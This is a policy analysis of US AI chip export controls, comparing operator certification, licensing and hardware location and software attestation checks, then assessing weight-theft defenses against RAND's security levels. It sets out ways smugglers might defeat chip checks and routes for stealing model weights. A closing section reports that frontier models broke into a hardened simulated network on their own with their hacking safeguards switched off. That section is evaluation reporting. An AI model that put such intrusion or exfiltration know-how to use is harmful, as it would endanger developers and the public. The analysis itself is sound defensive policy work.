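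The "trusted access" Singapore wants for its companies would be a similar status. If access depends on nationality, a Singaporean company can't earn it by improving its security.

### What case-by-case decisions cost

The research firm SemiAnalysis counted $12.58 billion of AI cloud business delayed or canceled in the first two weeks or so after the rule, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026). That total probably includes business with Chinese companies that BIS intended to stop, so it is a poor measure of the harm to legitimate buyers. Malaysia has more to lose from slow approvals than most countries. It has attracted nearly $100 billion in data center investment since 2021, and CNA's *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules* (2026) reports that analysts warn closer scrutiny could slow the sector's growth.

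Licensing also takes up officials' time. Malaysia alone planned to notify 117 approved data center projects of the new requirements, according to Malaysiakini's *Malaysia seeks US clarification on AI chip restrictions, probes alleged re-exports* (2026). Some of these projects will belong to American companies or need no advanced chips, but BIS expected only ten applications when it opened certification to data centers in 2024, and each licensed buyer may apply several times. Supporters can reply that BIS has reduced the work with the compute threshold and the exemptions. It would be harder to argue that the agency planned carefully for the remaining applications, because the Treasury Department and the National Security Council wrote the rule. "I have never seen a BIS rule that was not written by BIS," a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations told The Next Web.

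A licensing officer also knows more about the sale than about what happens to the chips afterward. Maxwell Roberts of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy has argued that BIS has difficulty verifying who uses chips after they reach a competitor. Bureaucracy Times' *Washington Tightens AI Chip Controls in Five Countries, but Enforcement Questions Remain* (2026) questions how much new licenses would add to better enforcement of the existing controls. If nobody follows up on a license, it depends on the buyer's honesty, just as a certificate does.

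Companies complain about uncertainty as much as delay. *Singapore defends status as a 'trusted business hub'* (Ang, 2026) quotes Serene Nah, who heads the data center company Digital Realty in the Asia-Pacific region, as saying the day after the announcement, "It's still an interim rule." BIS is taking comments until January 19, 2027, and may revise the terms. Morrison Foerster says BIS also made "contestable" assertions about the legality of earlier data center projects that served Chinese companies remotely, which leaves operators unsure about business they thought was lawful.

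Older requirements have confused companies too. In May 2026, BIS had to explain that a 2023 license requirement covering Chinese companies' operations abroad was still in force, according to Greenberg Traurig. BIS told genuine data center operators that they could keep using their existing chips "until further notice", according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *BIS Clarifies Export Licensing Requirement for Advanced Computing Items* (2026). A certificate might not have been more dependable, because the same agency left its data center certification standard unenforced and withdrew Samsung's and SK hynix's trusted status in China with a few months' notice.

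Relations with other governments are a harder problem, because the secrecy that helps officials act on intelligence also keeps them from justifying their decisions. BIS published no country-by-country evidence for choosing the five countries. The rule came days after news reports about Megaspeed, a Singapore company that US officials suspect of passing Nvidia chips to China. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing. Singapore's home affairs ministry has complained that the US Justice Department and FBI did little to help its investigations, despite repeated requests (Ng, 2026, *S'pore studying US chip export restrictions, seeking 'trusted access' for legitimate businesses*). Licensing officers need customs records and visits to data centers, and a government that feels mistreated may be less willing to allow either.

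Pressure can also lead governments to cooperate. Thailand's vice minister for commerce, Kirida Bhaopichitr, said the country did not want to become a transshipment hub and would examine data centers more closely. The promise came within days of the rule, so it is weak evidence of what Thai inspectors will do.

### Approving projects and packages

Earlier in 2026, BIS drafted a rule that would have extended licensing to the whole world. Fudan University's *The Trump Administration's New AI Export Review Shift* (2026), drawing on leaks to Bloomberg and other outlets, describes three tiers based on the size of the purchase:

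- Buyers of fewer than 1,000 Nvidia GB300 chips, which are much more powerful than H100s, would have had a limited exemption.
- Larger projects would probably have needed US approval before the exporter could even apply for a license, and might have had to admit US officials to inspect servers and read operating logs.
- A company wanting more than 200,000 chips would have needed security assurances from its government and would have had to make a "matching investment" in American AI.

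The last condition has no obvious connection to theft or diversion. Saif Khan, a former Biden administration official now at IFP, agreed that the draft could help keep the technology from spreading. But Khan called the license requirements "overly broad" and worried that the administration meant to use them as leverage over allies. The drawback of unexplained refusals is that a foreign buyer can't tell whether officials turned it down because of secret intelligence or because its government had not invested enough.

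A White House official told Axios that the draft did not reflect the president's position, and the administration had withdrawn it by March 13, eight days after Bloomberg's report. The November rule is narrower. For most countries, it requires a license only if their data centers serve Chinese or other embargoed customers on a large scale.

On March 16, a different part of the Commerce Department opened a new phase of the American AI Exports Program, which President Trump had created by executive order in July 2025. Consortia led by American industry can propose packages of chips, storage, models, security and applications. A "pre-set" consortium covers every layer and keeps a standing offer for foreign buyers, while an "on-demand" consortium forms for a particular deal. The commerce secretary chooses among the proposals after consulting other departments, and the winners get federal financing,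 diplomatic support and faster export licensing.

The financing is modest by the industry's standards. IFP puts the two likely lenders' combined funding at about $305 billion over six years, for projects of every kind, while the largest American cloud companies expected to invest $650 billion in AI in 2026 alone. A faster license may be worth more to those companies than the financing.

Choosing packages does not remove the staffing problem. According to IFP, the US government spent a year of intensive high-level work on its AI agreements with the Emirates and could not repeat that effort in dozens of countries at once. A pre-set consortium might spread the work over many sales, because officials would already know the companies and their equipment. If Commerce also adopted IFP's baseline security measures and had someone check that exporters met them, it would be certifying exporters, though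 each shipment might still need a license.

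## The case for verifying the hardware

Certification and licensing both depend on officials judging a company correctly. A third approach is to collect evidence from the chips. With the right security features, a chip could send a daily report of its rough location and the software it is running, so nobody would have to visit the building or take the operator's word.

Visitors can be fooled by fake or relabeled servers. The Washington Examiner's *Pass the Chip Security Act*, an opinion piece in favor of the bill discussed below, describes a smuggling case in which the defendants allegedly staged dummy servers in a warehouse and used hair dryers to remove and reattach labels. A secret number stored inside a chip is much harder to move than a label, which a smuggler can switch from one server to another in minutes.

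Electronic checks can also be frequent and cheap. An hourly check would give 8,760 readings a year for each chip, while an annual assessment gives one. Location checks would need a worldwide network of 100 to 500 trusted servers, which *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, estimates would cost $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year. Spread over a million chips, the higher figure is $12.50 per chip a year.

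Hardware checks also work after an operator sells a server, because the secret number stays with the chip, whereas the operator's certificate no longer gives officials any information about that server. The checks therefore cover resellers and small buyers who would never apply for a certificate.

### How a chip can show where it is

Location verification relies on the fact that no signal travels faster than light, which covers about 300 kilometers in a millisecond. It works in five steps:

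1. During manufacture, the chipmaker stores a private key (the secret number) in the chip and records a matching public key.
2. A trusted server at a known place sends the chip a random number and starts a clock. The number is new each time, so nobody can prepare the answer in advance.
3. The chip signs the number with its private key and sends it back.
4. The server stops the clock and checks the signature against the public key, which confirms that this particular chip answered.
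5. Half the elapsed time, multiplied by the speed of light, gives the greatest possible distance between the chip and the server.

Suppose a server in Singapore gets a reply after 4 milliseconds:

4 ms × 300 km per ms ÷ 2 = 600 km

Signals in optical fiber travel at about two-thirds of the speed of light, so the chip is probably within 400 kilometers. Even with a faster link, it could not be more than 600 kilometers away. Hainan, the nearest Chinese province, is more than 1,900 kilometers from Singapore, and a reply from there would take at least 12.7 milliseconds. The chip is therefore not in Hainan or on the Chinese mainland, although it could be in Malaysia or Indonesia.

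Replies to several servers narrow the chip's possible location to the area where all the circles overlap. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research group at Georgetown University, puts the accuracy at about 20 miles at best, according to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026). That is enough to tell Malaysia from China, but not Singapore from the Malaysian city of Johor Bahru, across a narrow strait, or one warehouse from another.

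Critics cited by CSIS warn that smugglers could fake a location with proxies, virtual private networks or artificial delays. These tricks work poorly here, though they work well against systems that guess a location from an internet address. Extra delay only makes a chip look farther away, and a proxy next to the server can't sign the random number, so it has to forward it to the real chip and wait. Delay can still cause trouble for honest operators, because a chip that takes 10 milliseconds to produce a signature adds 1,500 kilometers to the radius. Chipmakers would therefore have to make the reply fast. CSIS estimates that the necessary firmware update would cost less than $1 million.

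Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, call protecting the private key the main security issue, because anyone who extracts it can put it in another machine and answer verification requests from anywhere.

### How a chip can show what it is running

Remote attestation uses the same kind of key to prove which software a machine has loaded. *Hardware-Enabled Verifiability Standards in the Age of AI* (Ruiloba Portilla, 2025) describes the process as a chain. When the machine starts, a small piece of built-in code computes a short fingerprint, or hash, of the next piece of software. The hash changes if anyone alters that software. The built-in code stores the hash in protected memory and hands control to the next piece, which does the same for the one after it. The chain can run from the firmware through the operating system to the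 applications.

Someone at another location can then send the machine a random number and get back a signed message containing that number and the stored hashes. If the hashes match those of approved software, the machine loaded what its operator claims. A related feature, secure boot, prevents a machine from starting software that lacks the manufacturer's signature. Attestation is easier to forge if the hardware is weak because it depends on a secret stored on the device, whereas secure boot needs only a public key that nobody can overwrite.

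Attestation could help prevent theft as well as diversion. A developer could send encrypted weights to a foreign data center and release the decryption key only to machines that attest they are running approved software. Confidential computing, which some Nvidia chips already support, protects data while the chip is using it, so even an administrator with full control of the server should be unable to read the weights. But attestation doesn't show whether the approved software has a security flaw, or who is using it and for what purpose, since a hospital and a weapons laboratory could run the same training software.

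Specialists consider this kind of protection important and unfinished. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) drew on more than 20 leaders and experts from industry, government and research to rank areas that needed work. Confidential computing ranked fourth in importance, better protocols for auditing AI companies seventh, and a tamper-proof hardware module for weights eighth, so the participants saw a need for auditors as well as secure hardware.

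Physical enclosures protect the keys. A tamper-evident enclosure shows marks if someone has opened it, which helps only if an inspector or a camera checks for them. A tamper-responding enclosure responds to tampering without anyone having to notice it. Scher and Thiergart describe a secure processor that sits beside the AI chip, inside a casing that destroys the chip if it detects tampering. They estimate that engineers could design and test one version in less than two years and fit it to existing chips.

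### The Chip Security Act

Congress is close to passing a law on chip location, although the law may not require any new technology. Senator Tom Cotton and Representative Bill Huizenga introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025. According to CSIS, the original Senate bill required location verification within 180 days, followed by a study of stronger features, such as the ability to slow down a diverted chip. The House Foreign Affairs Committee advanced its version 42–0 on March 26, 2026, as reported in Ripon Advance's *GOP members applaud committee action advancing Huizenga’s Chip Security Act*.

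The committee's version gave the Commerce Department up to a year to impose the requirement. Rehman (2026) points out in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* that it also defined a "chip security mechanism" broadly enough to include "periodic on-site audits or inventories". Commerce could therefore satisfy the bill with in-person server counts. Rehman, who claims no legal expertise, reasonably objects that "periodic" visits need not be unannounced, so a smuggler might have time to prepare.

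By December 4, 2026, House and Senate leaders had agreed to attach the act to the annual defense bill, which Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. Senator Tim Scott had given the last approval needed, according to *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026). The leaders had not yet released the final text. Faisal describes the requirement as "location tracking or inventory monitoring", which suggests that Commerce could still choose between tracking by machine and inventory checks by people.

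### Certifying the chip instead of the operator

In May 2025, Tao Burga of the Institute for Progress proposed rewarding buyers for choosing more secure chips. *Conditional Export Controls on AI Chips* argues that smugglers could exploit the AI Diffusion Rule's license-free limit of about 1,700 H100-equivalent chips a year per buyer by setting up shell companies online for a few thousand dollars each. Burga would cut the limit to 200 chips in countries with a high risk of diversion, but keep it at 1,700 for chips with a new "High Security" certification.

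A smuggler who wanted 10,000 chips would need six shell companies at 1,700 chips per company but 50 at 200 per company, and each extra company is another chance to get caught. Burga's list of risky destinations included Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand, four of the five countries that BIS singled out in November 2026.

Under Burga's draft rule, a chip would qualify if it let the exporter and BIS check regularly that it had not moved to a barred destination, or if it became much less useful there. It would also need protection against tampering, preferably one that a smuggler would have to defeat separately on every chip. BIS would certify each chip model once, and that certification would cover every identical chip. Exporters would have to report any tampering they learned of, and BIS could revoke the certification if the protection failed.

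This would be far less work for BIS than reviewing operators one by one. It would also be fairly safe to try, since certified chips would keep the old limit while uncertified ones faced a tighter one. BIS did something similar in 2016, when it exempted strongly encrypted data from some export rules, and the large American cloud companies now sell services that meet its encryption standard. But the 1,700-chip limit ended along with the Diffusion Rule, so the government would probably have to create a new limit before it could offer an exception.

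### Checking a rival government

Scher and Thiergart consider a harder problem, in which governments such as those of the United States and China agree to limit AI development and each wants proof that the other is complying. The first step is to locate the chips, because their supply chain is narrow and secret data centers may be hard to find. The second is to show that nobody is using the known chips for a banned training run. An operator could record what every chip did, let a verifier rerun a sample of the work, and show that the unexplained chip-hours were too few for a large violation.

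Another proposal is to restrict the connections between chips. A group of 128 chips might have fast links to each other and a very slow link to everything else. The slow link could carry text to and from users, but it would be too slow for the group to join thousands of other chips in training a large model efficiently. The restriction works whoever the customer is, so a government could also use it on an operator it did not fully trust.

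Most of the mechanisms they examined need years of research and development, but they write that physical access, such as inspections, can often substitute in the meantime. A government that wants assurance this year will therefore depend largely on inspectors, whichever approach it prefers.

### Readiness and the fear of back doors

The Semiconductor Industry Association, which represents chipmakers including Nvidia, called the bill's tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March 2026. But Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor, said Nvidia's representatives reacted in technical discussions with "yeah, of course we can do this", according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Nvidia never put this in writing and did not respond to requests for confirmation.

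Nvidia's later conduct supports Foster. On November 30, 2026, Nvidia announced that it would require "neoclouds" (companies that rent out AI chips) based outside the United States to use its Fleet Intelligence tool. The tool lets customers verify the identity and location of their chips for BIS audits, and it already covered more than 100,000 chips. *Nvidia export compliance push aims to ‘protect American technology’* (Stanciuc, 2026) cites Bloomberg's description of the announcement as a shift from Nvidia's past opposition to tighter controls.

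Rough location checks therefore look feasible on a large scale, but it is less certain that they would withstand a determined smuggler. When Nvidia introduced Fleet Intelligence in December 2025, it would not say whether the tool could prevent smuggling, according to Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026). Nvidia has also given no start date for the new requirement.

Chipmakers worry that foreign buyers will see any such feature as a back door. In July 2025, Chinese regulators summoned Nvidia over alleged "backdoor security risks" in its H20 chip. Nvidia denied the allegation. CSIS compares the problem to the Clipper chip of the 1990s, which the US National Security Agency backed and which gave the government access to encryption keys. Foreign companies responded by marketing alternatives on privacy grounds.

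Burga replies that a location check reveals only a broad area and sends no private data. Officials would learn much less about a business from it than from the customer list that operators had to submit for Data Center VEU status. Burga's draft rule also allows chips that an exporter can slow down or disable remotely. The reply is weaker for these chips, because they would give someone abroad the power that buyers fear. A government could avoid much of the dispute by requiring only location checks, but it would then be able to detect diversion without being able to stop it.

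### When the owner is the adversary

Most security hardware protects its owner from outsiders, but a data center's owner may be the one cheating, with months of undisturbed access to the chips. Ruiloba Portilla notes that researchers have broken hardware security before and that manufacturers can't patch flaws in hardware they have already made. A single flaw might undermine the evidence from every chip of the same model, whereas a dishonest operator compromises only its own sites.

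Supporters argue that the hardware's security features don't need to be perfect if breaking them is expensive. If a smuggler must spend days of skilled work on each chip, diverting thousands becomes slow and costly. This argument is much weaker for a state that wants a few hundred chips for an important project. Burga accepts this and opposes using the features to justify sales to China or Russia.

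A smuggler could also disconnect a chip. Burga argues that BIS would notice when the chip stopped responding, but CSIS points out that large cloud companies rarely run all their chips at once and that some data centers have no outside connection. If 3 percent of an operator's 100,000 chips were switched off on an ordinary day, 500 stolen chips could go unnoticed among those 3,000. BIS could reduce this problem by requiring every chip to respond at least once a month and sending inspectors to look for any that did not.

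Data centers cut off from the internet are a harder case because isolation is a good way to protect weights. Requiring every chip to contact an outside server would help against diversion but give thieves another connection to attack. The signed replies are tiny, so an operator could pass them through a narrow, closely monitored gateway. Alternatively, BIS could exempt isolated sites and inspect them more often.

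### Who the customer is

Even perfect location data would not reveal diversion through rented compute. CSIS writes that a chip in Singapore "might serve a U.S. university or a Chinese military ...". Whether an exporter needs a license can depend on where the customer's ultimate parent company has its headquarters, and the chip does not contain that information.

Hardware could still make an operator's records harder to falsify. If the operator claimed that 2,000 chips had spent three months serving local banks, signed usage logs might show that the chips had instead run one large training job. An investigator would then know which account to examine, but would need company records, payment details and perhaps an informant to find out who was behind it. CSIS recommends that cloud providers verify their customers the way banks do.

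### What hardware could check for a certificate

The table applies these methods to the main conditions that a certified operator would have to meet, assuming the security features work.

| Condition | What hardware could show | What people would still have to do |
|---|---|---|
| Chips stay in the approved country | Reply times too short for a barred country | Look for silent chips and check sites near borders |
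| Chips stay at the approved address | Very little, given an error of 20 miles or more | Count the chips in the building |
| Limits on chips in each country | A rough count by country | Work out which companies belong to the same group |
| Only approved software handles the weights | Hashes of the software in use | Decide which software is safe enough to approve |
| Caps on output rates | Whether the approved limiter is running | Find and test any route that bypasses it |
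| No barred customers | The size and timing of jobs | Trace who owns and controls the customer |
| No ties to barred militaries | Nothing | Investigate owners, lenders and research partners |
| Staff vetting | Nothing | Check backgrounds and interview employees |

Hardware verification and data center certification compete most directly over controlling where chips go. If a government could reliably see which country every chip was in, it would have less reason to care whether the buyer was trustworthy, and it could offer easier access to anyone who bought the secure chips. An operator that wanted only chips might then see no point in paying for guards, staff vetting and annual assessments. Because easier access to chips is the main reward for protecting weights under certification, stopping smuggling through hardware could leave governments with less influence over weight security.

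Certification and location checks on chips can also work together. Burga notes that BIS required applicants for National status to be able to verify that chips had not left the destination country, and named delay-based location checks as one way to do so. A certificate gives inspectors the right to enter a building, and the chips' responses can show them which chips to ask about. If 49,900 of an operator's 50,000 chips have responded that month, the inspector can spend the visit asking about the other 100.

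Attestation could also help detect changes made after an assessor's visit. If the assessor records a hash of the approved output limiter and its settings, later attestations would show whether the operator had since raised the cap. This requires that the limiter run on equipment that supports attestation and that someone be responsible for reading the results.

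## Whether the security standards would stop weight theft

An operator can meet every condition of its certificate and still lose a model's weights if the thief can overcome the defenses the standard requires. Whether a standard is good enough therefore depends on who the thief is, since defenses that keep out criminals may barely delay a foreign intelligence service.

### RAND's five security levels

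Most work on weight security uses a scale from *Securing AI Model Weights*, a report by the research organization RAND (2024) that also lists 38 methods a thief could use. These include exploiting software flaws, stealing passwords, bribery, wiretapping, planting job applicants, tampering with equipment and taking over the building by military force. Attackers have already used the vast majority of these methods against real systems. Some are cheap, such as using a $180 USB cable that gives an attacker remote control of a device.

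RAND divided attackers into five grades by the people, time and money they could put into a single operation. It interviewed 32 experts, including national security officials and security staff at frontier AI companies, and drew on their views to score how likely each grade was to succeed with each attack method. Each of the five security levels, SL1 to SL5, describes the defenses that should stop one grade of attacker and includes the measures of the levels below it.

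| Level | Attacker it should usually stop | Resources for one operation, at most | Main additions |
|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | One person, several days, $1,000 | Access controls, multifactor login, regular software updates |
| SL2 | Professional opportunists | One professional, several weeks, $10,000 | Weights on servers only, encrypted transfers, guarded data centers, outside security reviews |
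| SL3 | Crime syndicates and insiders | Ten professionals, several months, $1 million | Dedicated devices for weights, narrow software interfaces, an insider-threat program, two independent layers of defense |
| SL4 | Leading state hacking groups on standard operations | 100 people, a year, $10 million | Isolated storage, output limits enforced by hardware, confidential computing, four independent layers |
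| SL5 | The most capable states on their top priorities | 1,000 people, several years, $1 billion | Storage with no outside connection, supervised access for everyone, trusted suppliers only, eight independent layers |

The step from SL3 to SL4 is especially large. Eight of the 38 methods are probably beyond criminals and insiders but feasible for states, so a company that has prepared only for criminals may have no defense against them. RAND also assumes that state attackers know many zero-days, software flaws the maker has not yet found or fixed. At SL4, it therefore calls for protection built into hardware at the most critical points, rather than relying on software.

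RAND warns that strength against one kind of attack does not make up for weakness against another. A thief can bribe an employee of an operator with excellent software security but poor staff vetting. An assessor who averaged each operator's scores across categories would therefore overrate many of them.

The levels rest on expert opinion, and the experts disagreed most about defending against states. Some thought the SL3 measures would stop every attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority state operation. They also had a "heated debate" about limits on output rates like the one in BIS's Supplement No. 10, which some called extremely useful and others said would not work and would badly disrupt legitimate use. RAND says its measures are not a complete standard or a compliance regime, so a government could not expect assessors to agree on what an "SL4" certificate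 meant.

RAND mostly assumed that a foreign state would try to steal the weights secretly. It says that weights will be much harder for companies to protect in a country whose intelligence services use state power against organizations on its soil. This is a particular problem for certified data centers abroad because the host government controls the police, the power supply and the border, even though it may have given Washington assurances.

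*Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, July 2026) extends the scale to the techniques and know-how behind AI models. It identifies 44 attack methods and proposes five matching levels. Someone can pass on one of these techniques in a few lines of code or a short conversation. A rival that obtained enough of them could build a comparable model without breaking into a data center, although it would still need the chips to train one.

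### Where FedRAMP High falls on the scale

FedRAMP High is for cloud services that hold the US government's most sensitive unclassified information, typically records such as those of police and emergency services. A breach of these services could do severe or catastrophic damage. The version based on the fifth revision of SP 800-53 contains 410 controls, including rules on who can log in, what the system records, how the provider encrypts data, how it screens staff and how it responds to a breach. The annual assessment includes an attempt to break in. Between assessments, FedRAMP's traditional rules require the provider to scan for known flaws every month and fix serious ones within 30 days.

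RAND lists compliance with FedRAMP High as one of several dozen measures at SL4, so a data center that complies has not necessarily reached SL4 and could lack all the other measures. The table compares some of RAND's measures with the requirements that Supplement No. 10 set for operators, including its FedRAMP requirement. The comparison is an inference from the two lists, not a rating by RAND or BIS.

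| RAND measure | Level | In Supplement No. 10? |
|---|---|---|
| Data centers guarded or locked at all times | SL3 | Yes |
| Dedicated devices for weights | SL3 | Yes |
| Narrow interfaces to the weights | SL3 | Yes, above a set speed |
| Insider-threat program | SL3 | Yes |
| Attacks by an elite outside team that knows the design and code | SL3 | Partly, through more ordinary tests |
| FedRAMP High | SL4 | Yes |
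| Hardware-enforced limits on output rates | SL4 | Limits, but not necessarily in hardware |
| Repeated trial attempts to steal the weights | SL4 | Apparently not |
| Confidential computing | SL4 | Apparently not |
| Protection equal to that for top-secret compartmented information | SL5 | Only some construction rules |

On this comparison, FedRAMP High alone offers roughly SL2 protection for weights, with many SL3 measures. The rest of Supplement No. 10 brings an operator close to SL3 and adds a few measures from higher levels. A certified operator would probably have stopped most criminal groups and made theft difficult for a dishonest employee, but a leading intelligence service could probably still have stolen the weights.

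FedRAMP High has far more controls than SP 800-171, the general standard that RAND expects at SL3. But most of the additional controls protect ordinary government data and do not close the routes that matter most for weights, such as a fast internal connection to the storage servers, so they are a weak argument for a higher rating.

Certifying a data center also protects only the copies of the weights it holds. RAND considers weights in five settings: training, research, a developer's internal use, public services, and separate organizations that run the model themselves. Thiergart (2025, *Security*) noted in a May 2025 talk that researchers at AI companies sometimes still kept weights on their own hardware and laptops. A thief with a choice of targets would probably go after those copies rather than the ones in a guarded data center.

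### What common standards miss in a training cluster

The Foundation for American Innovation examined this mismatch in its February 2026 review of widely used standards, including SP 800-53, SP 800-171 and the international standard ISO/IEC 27001. It found several places where the standards' assumptions do not hold in a data center that one company owns and uses only to train frontier models.

**Internal traffic.** Most standards focus on data entering or leaving a data center, where the operator can install equipment to inspect it. During training, most traffic moves between chips inside the building, often with no point where it could be inspected. For example, 10,000 chips, each with a 400-gigabit-per-second link, could together move 500 terabytes per second. A one-terabyte copy of the weights would equal two milliseconds of that traffic, so a monitor that looks for unusually large transfers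 would be unlikely to detect it.

**Management networks.** Each server contains a separate computer, called a baseboard management controller, that lets administrators restart or repair the machine remotely. Other management software assigns work to the chips and updates them. An intruder who takes over the management network may be able to control the whole cluster. The foundation recommends that operators isolate this network and give it their strictest protection.

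Chips, network cards and switches all run built-in software, called firmware, which the operator has to trust. Only a few companies make the specialized equipment for AI, so even a large buyer has limited power to demand changes or see how the firmware works.

During a long training run, the system regularly saves a copy of the model, called a checkpoint, so that a breakdown does not destroy months of work. A run that saved one every three hours for 90 days would produce 720 checkpoints. Each is a usable version of the model at that point in training, but an operator following an ordinary security standard might treat them all as routine backups.

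Electronic equipment gives off radio signals and other emanations that a skilled attacker can sometimes use to reconstruct the data it is processing. Outside classified facilities, data center standards rarely require enough shielding against this.

The foundation also notes that stopping a cluster to investigate a suspected intrusion wastes computing time. If an hour on one chip is worth $2, pausing 100,000 chips for a day costs $4.8 million. A security team that has to justify that sum to its managers will want strong evidence, which a careful thief is unlikely to leave, before it stops the cluster.

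The foundation still considers the existing standards effective for the environments they were written for, and it recommends adding AI-specific requirements to them, starting from the high-impact controls in SP 800-53. BIS did something like this in Supplement No. 10 when it added rules on weights to FedRAMP High. But the foundation reviewed only training centers with a single user. A certified cloud company that rents chips to many customers would also have to keep those customers isolated from one another.

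### Standards written for AI data centers

The most demanding of the newer standards comes from the SL5 Task Force, a nonprofit effort that includes security staff from frontier laboratories and data center companies. It wants laboratories to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and to switch to it within six months of deciding to. Its first draft, *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, March 2026), sets out requirements from ten families of SP 800-53 controls and concentrates on measures that take years to prepare, such as constructing buildings and redesigning chips.

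An SL5 laboratory would do its development, training and internal work on a network with no connection to the outside world. Within that network, the weights would stay in "weight enclaves", each in a single building. A physical limit on outgoing bandwidth would stop anyone from copying the weights out, even if every other defense failed. Only tested and cryptographically signed software could run there. The buildings would follow construction rules for rooms that hold highly classified information, and at least two authorized people would have to be present in the protected areas at all times.

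Under these rules, nobody could write and run code interactively inside an enclave, so a researcher who wanted to try an idea on the actual weights would have to wait for the code to be tested and signed. Large transfers between enclaves would have to be made on encrypted drives, and Thiergart and colleagues acknowledge that this could make it infeasible to train one model across several sites. Laboratories that depend on training across distant data centers would have a strong reason to delay adopting the standard.

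An operator could not reach SL5 today just by spending more money. Nvidia's Blackwell chips rely on the server's main processor for part of their memory protection, and the security features of commercial AI chips are not designed to stop an attacker with physical access. Thiergart and colleagues are also unsure whether private companies can vet staff well enough without a government's help. Their draft lets a company's chief security officer or site security manager approve the company's own facility, so a government that adopted the standard would need to give that job to an outsider.

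The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US agency that wrote SP 800-53, has drafted a second standard, SP 800-239. The law firm Wiley describes the draft in *A New Framework for AI Data Center Security* (2026). It covers access, management, computing and storage, and considers threats such as dishonest insiders, altered firmware and interception of data between sites. NIST recommends giving each user and device as little access as possible, monitoring the gateway through which users reach the models, and having a person approve critical steps such as putting a model into service.

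SP 800-239 would disrupt daily work much less than SL5, although human approvals and tighter access would slow some tasks. The draft excludes the building, the site perimeter, power and cooling systems, the supply chain and personnel, which NIST plans to address in related work. NIST's *Securing AI Data Center* lists several of these subjects on the agenda of a July 2026 workshop. The draft is voluntary, but NIST guidance has often been written into government contracts, so a future certificate could well refer to it. On its own, it would be a poor standard for certifying protection against weight theft, because it doesn't cover a thief bribing an administrator or tampering with equipment before delivery.

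RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) also presents a design for a data center that runs finished models at SL5. The design strictly separates parts of the system and uses "data diodes", devices that let data flow in only one direction. Engineers would check the most important components with mathematical proofs. RAND says operators could build such a center today with proven technology, whereas in 2024 it considered SL5 out of reach. The narrower purpose helps explain the difference, since a center that only runs finished models doesn't need the constant changes that research requires.

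The design requires limited connectivity, software that stays fixed, and very restricted physical access. RAND says these constraints limit the design's general use, and therefore recommends it for national security, emergency response and pilot projects. A popular chatbot, for example, needs a fast connection to millions of people and frequent updates. A government could require the design for a few centers with especially dangerous models, but requiring it of every certified operator would probably drive most of them out of the scheme.

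### What the laboratories claim, and the record of theft

Laboratories say little in public about where they stand on RAND's scale. In May 2025, Thiergart informally estimated that most were finishing SL2 and moving into SL3, with a few perhaps starting on SL4 and some much further behind. The same month, Anthropic announced protections meant to stop sophisticated non-state attackers. That target is close to SL3, although it excludes sophisticated insiders. The protections included limits on outgoing bandwidth, so at least one laboratory found such limits workable.

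Both statements are now a year and a half old, and the laboratories have probably improved since. But IST's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce* says that current industry best practice does not reach SL5, and that laboratories will probably not reach it before AI can automate AI research unless they change course. A law may make the slower ones improve faster. Nee's *Addressing emerging AI security requirements in new laws through AI model weights* reports that, from January 1, 2027, Illinois will require large frontier developers to protect their weights against theft and tampering, whether or not their data centers are certified.

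No outside attacker is publicly known to have stolen a frontier model's weights. The International AI Safety Report, a review by an international group of experts, found no documented case as of December 2025, and none appears to have come to light in the following year. People with permission to hold weights have leaked them, however, and RAND mentions two cases. In 2023, Meta gave the weights of its LLaMA model to approved researchers, and they soon appeared on the open internet. In early 2024, the chief executive of the French company Mistral said that an employee of a customer with early access had leaked a compressed version of one of its models. The Mistral case is a warning for certification because the customer was in much the same position as a trusted operator.

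A clean public record is weak evidence that nobody has stolen weights since. RAND writes that most advanced intrusions last for years before anyone discovers them, and several of its experts said that the public never hears about the vast majority of attacks by well-funded states. Suppose there had been ten thefts and each had a 10 percent chance of becoming public:

0.9^10 ≈ 0.35

There would still be a 35 percent chance of hearing about none of them. Governments may know more, but a company that finds an intrusion has commercial reasons not to disclose it.

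Rivals may also have found an easier method than stealing weights. In September 2026, US agencies accused six AI companies based in China of large-scale distillation, according to eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026). The companies allegedly used the answers of Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok to extract their abilities. If a rival can get much of what it wants through ordinary accounts, it has less reason to risk breaking into a data center. Better protection for weights would then prevent less harm than the value of the weights suggests.

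### AI models as attackers

RAND's attacker levels made sense in 2024, when breaking into a well-protected network took a team of specialists, but AI models now do some of that work for very little money.

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) builds simulated company networks and tests whether models can break into them. In April 2026, a model completed AISI's small, weakly defended network for the first time. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that by December, two OpenAI models had solved Zero Energy, a much harder network with stronger controls and no deliberately planted way in. Both models succeeded in every completed run without human help, while OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol had failed every time. The median cost for GPT-6.2 Astra was $168, well within the $1,000 budget RAND assumes for its weakest attackers.

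The test conditions favored the attacker. AISI had turned off the models' safeguards against hacking, and nobody was defending the network. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) adds that a setup error gave GPT-6.2 Astra a head start. In its fastest run, the model finished in 5 hours and 18 minutes. A frontier data center should have staff watching for intruders at all hours, and they might have noticed the attack and cut it off in that time. The result means that a well-configured network with no one watching it is no longer much of an obstacle, but not that anyone with $168 can steal a frontier model. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre wants organizations to reassess their resilience.

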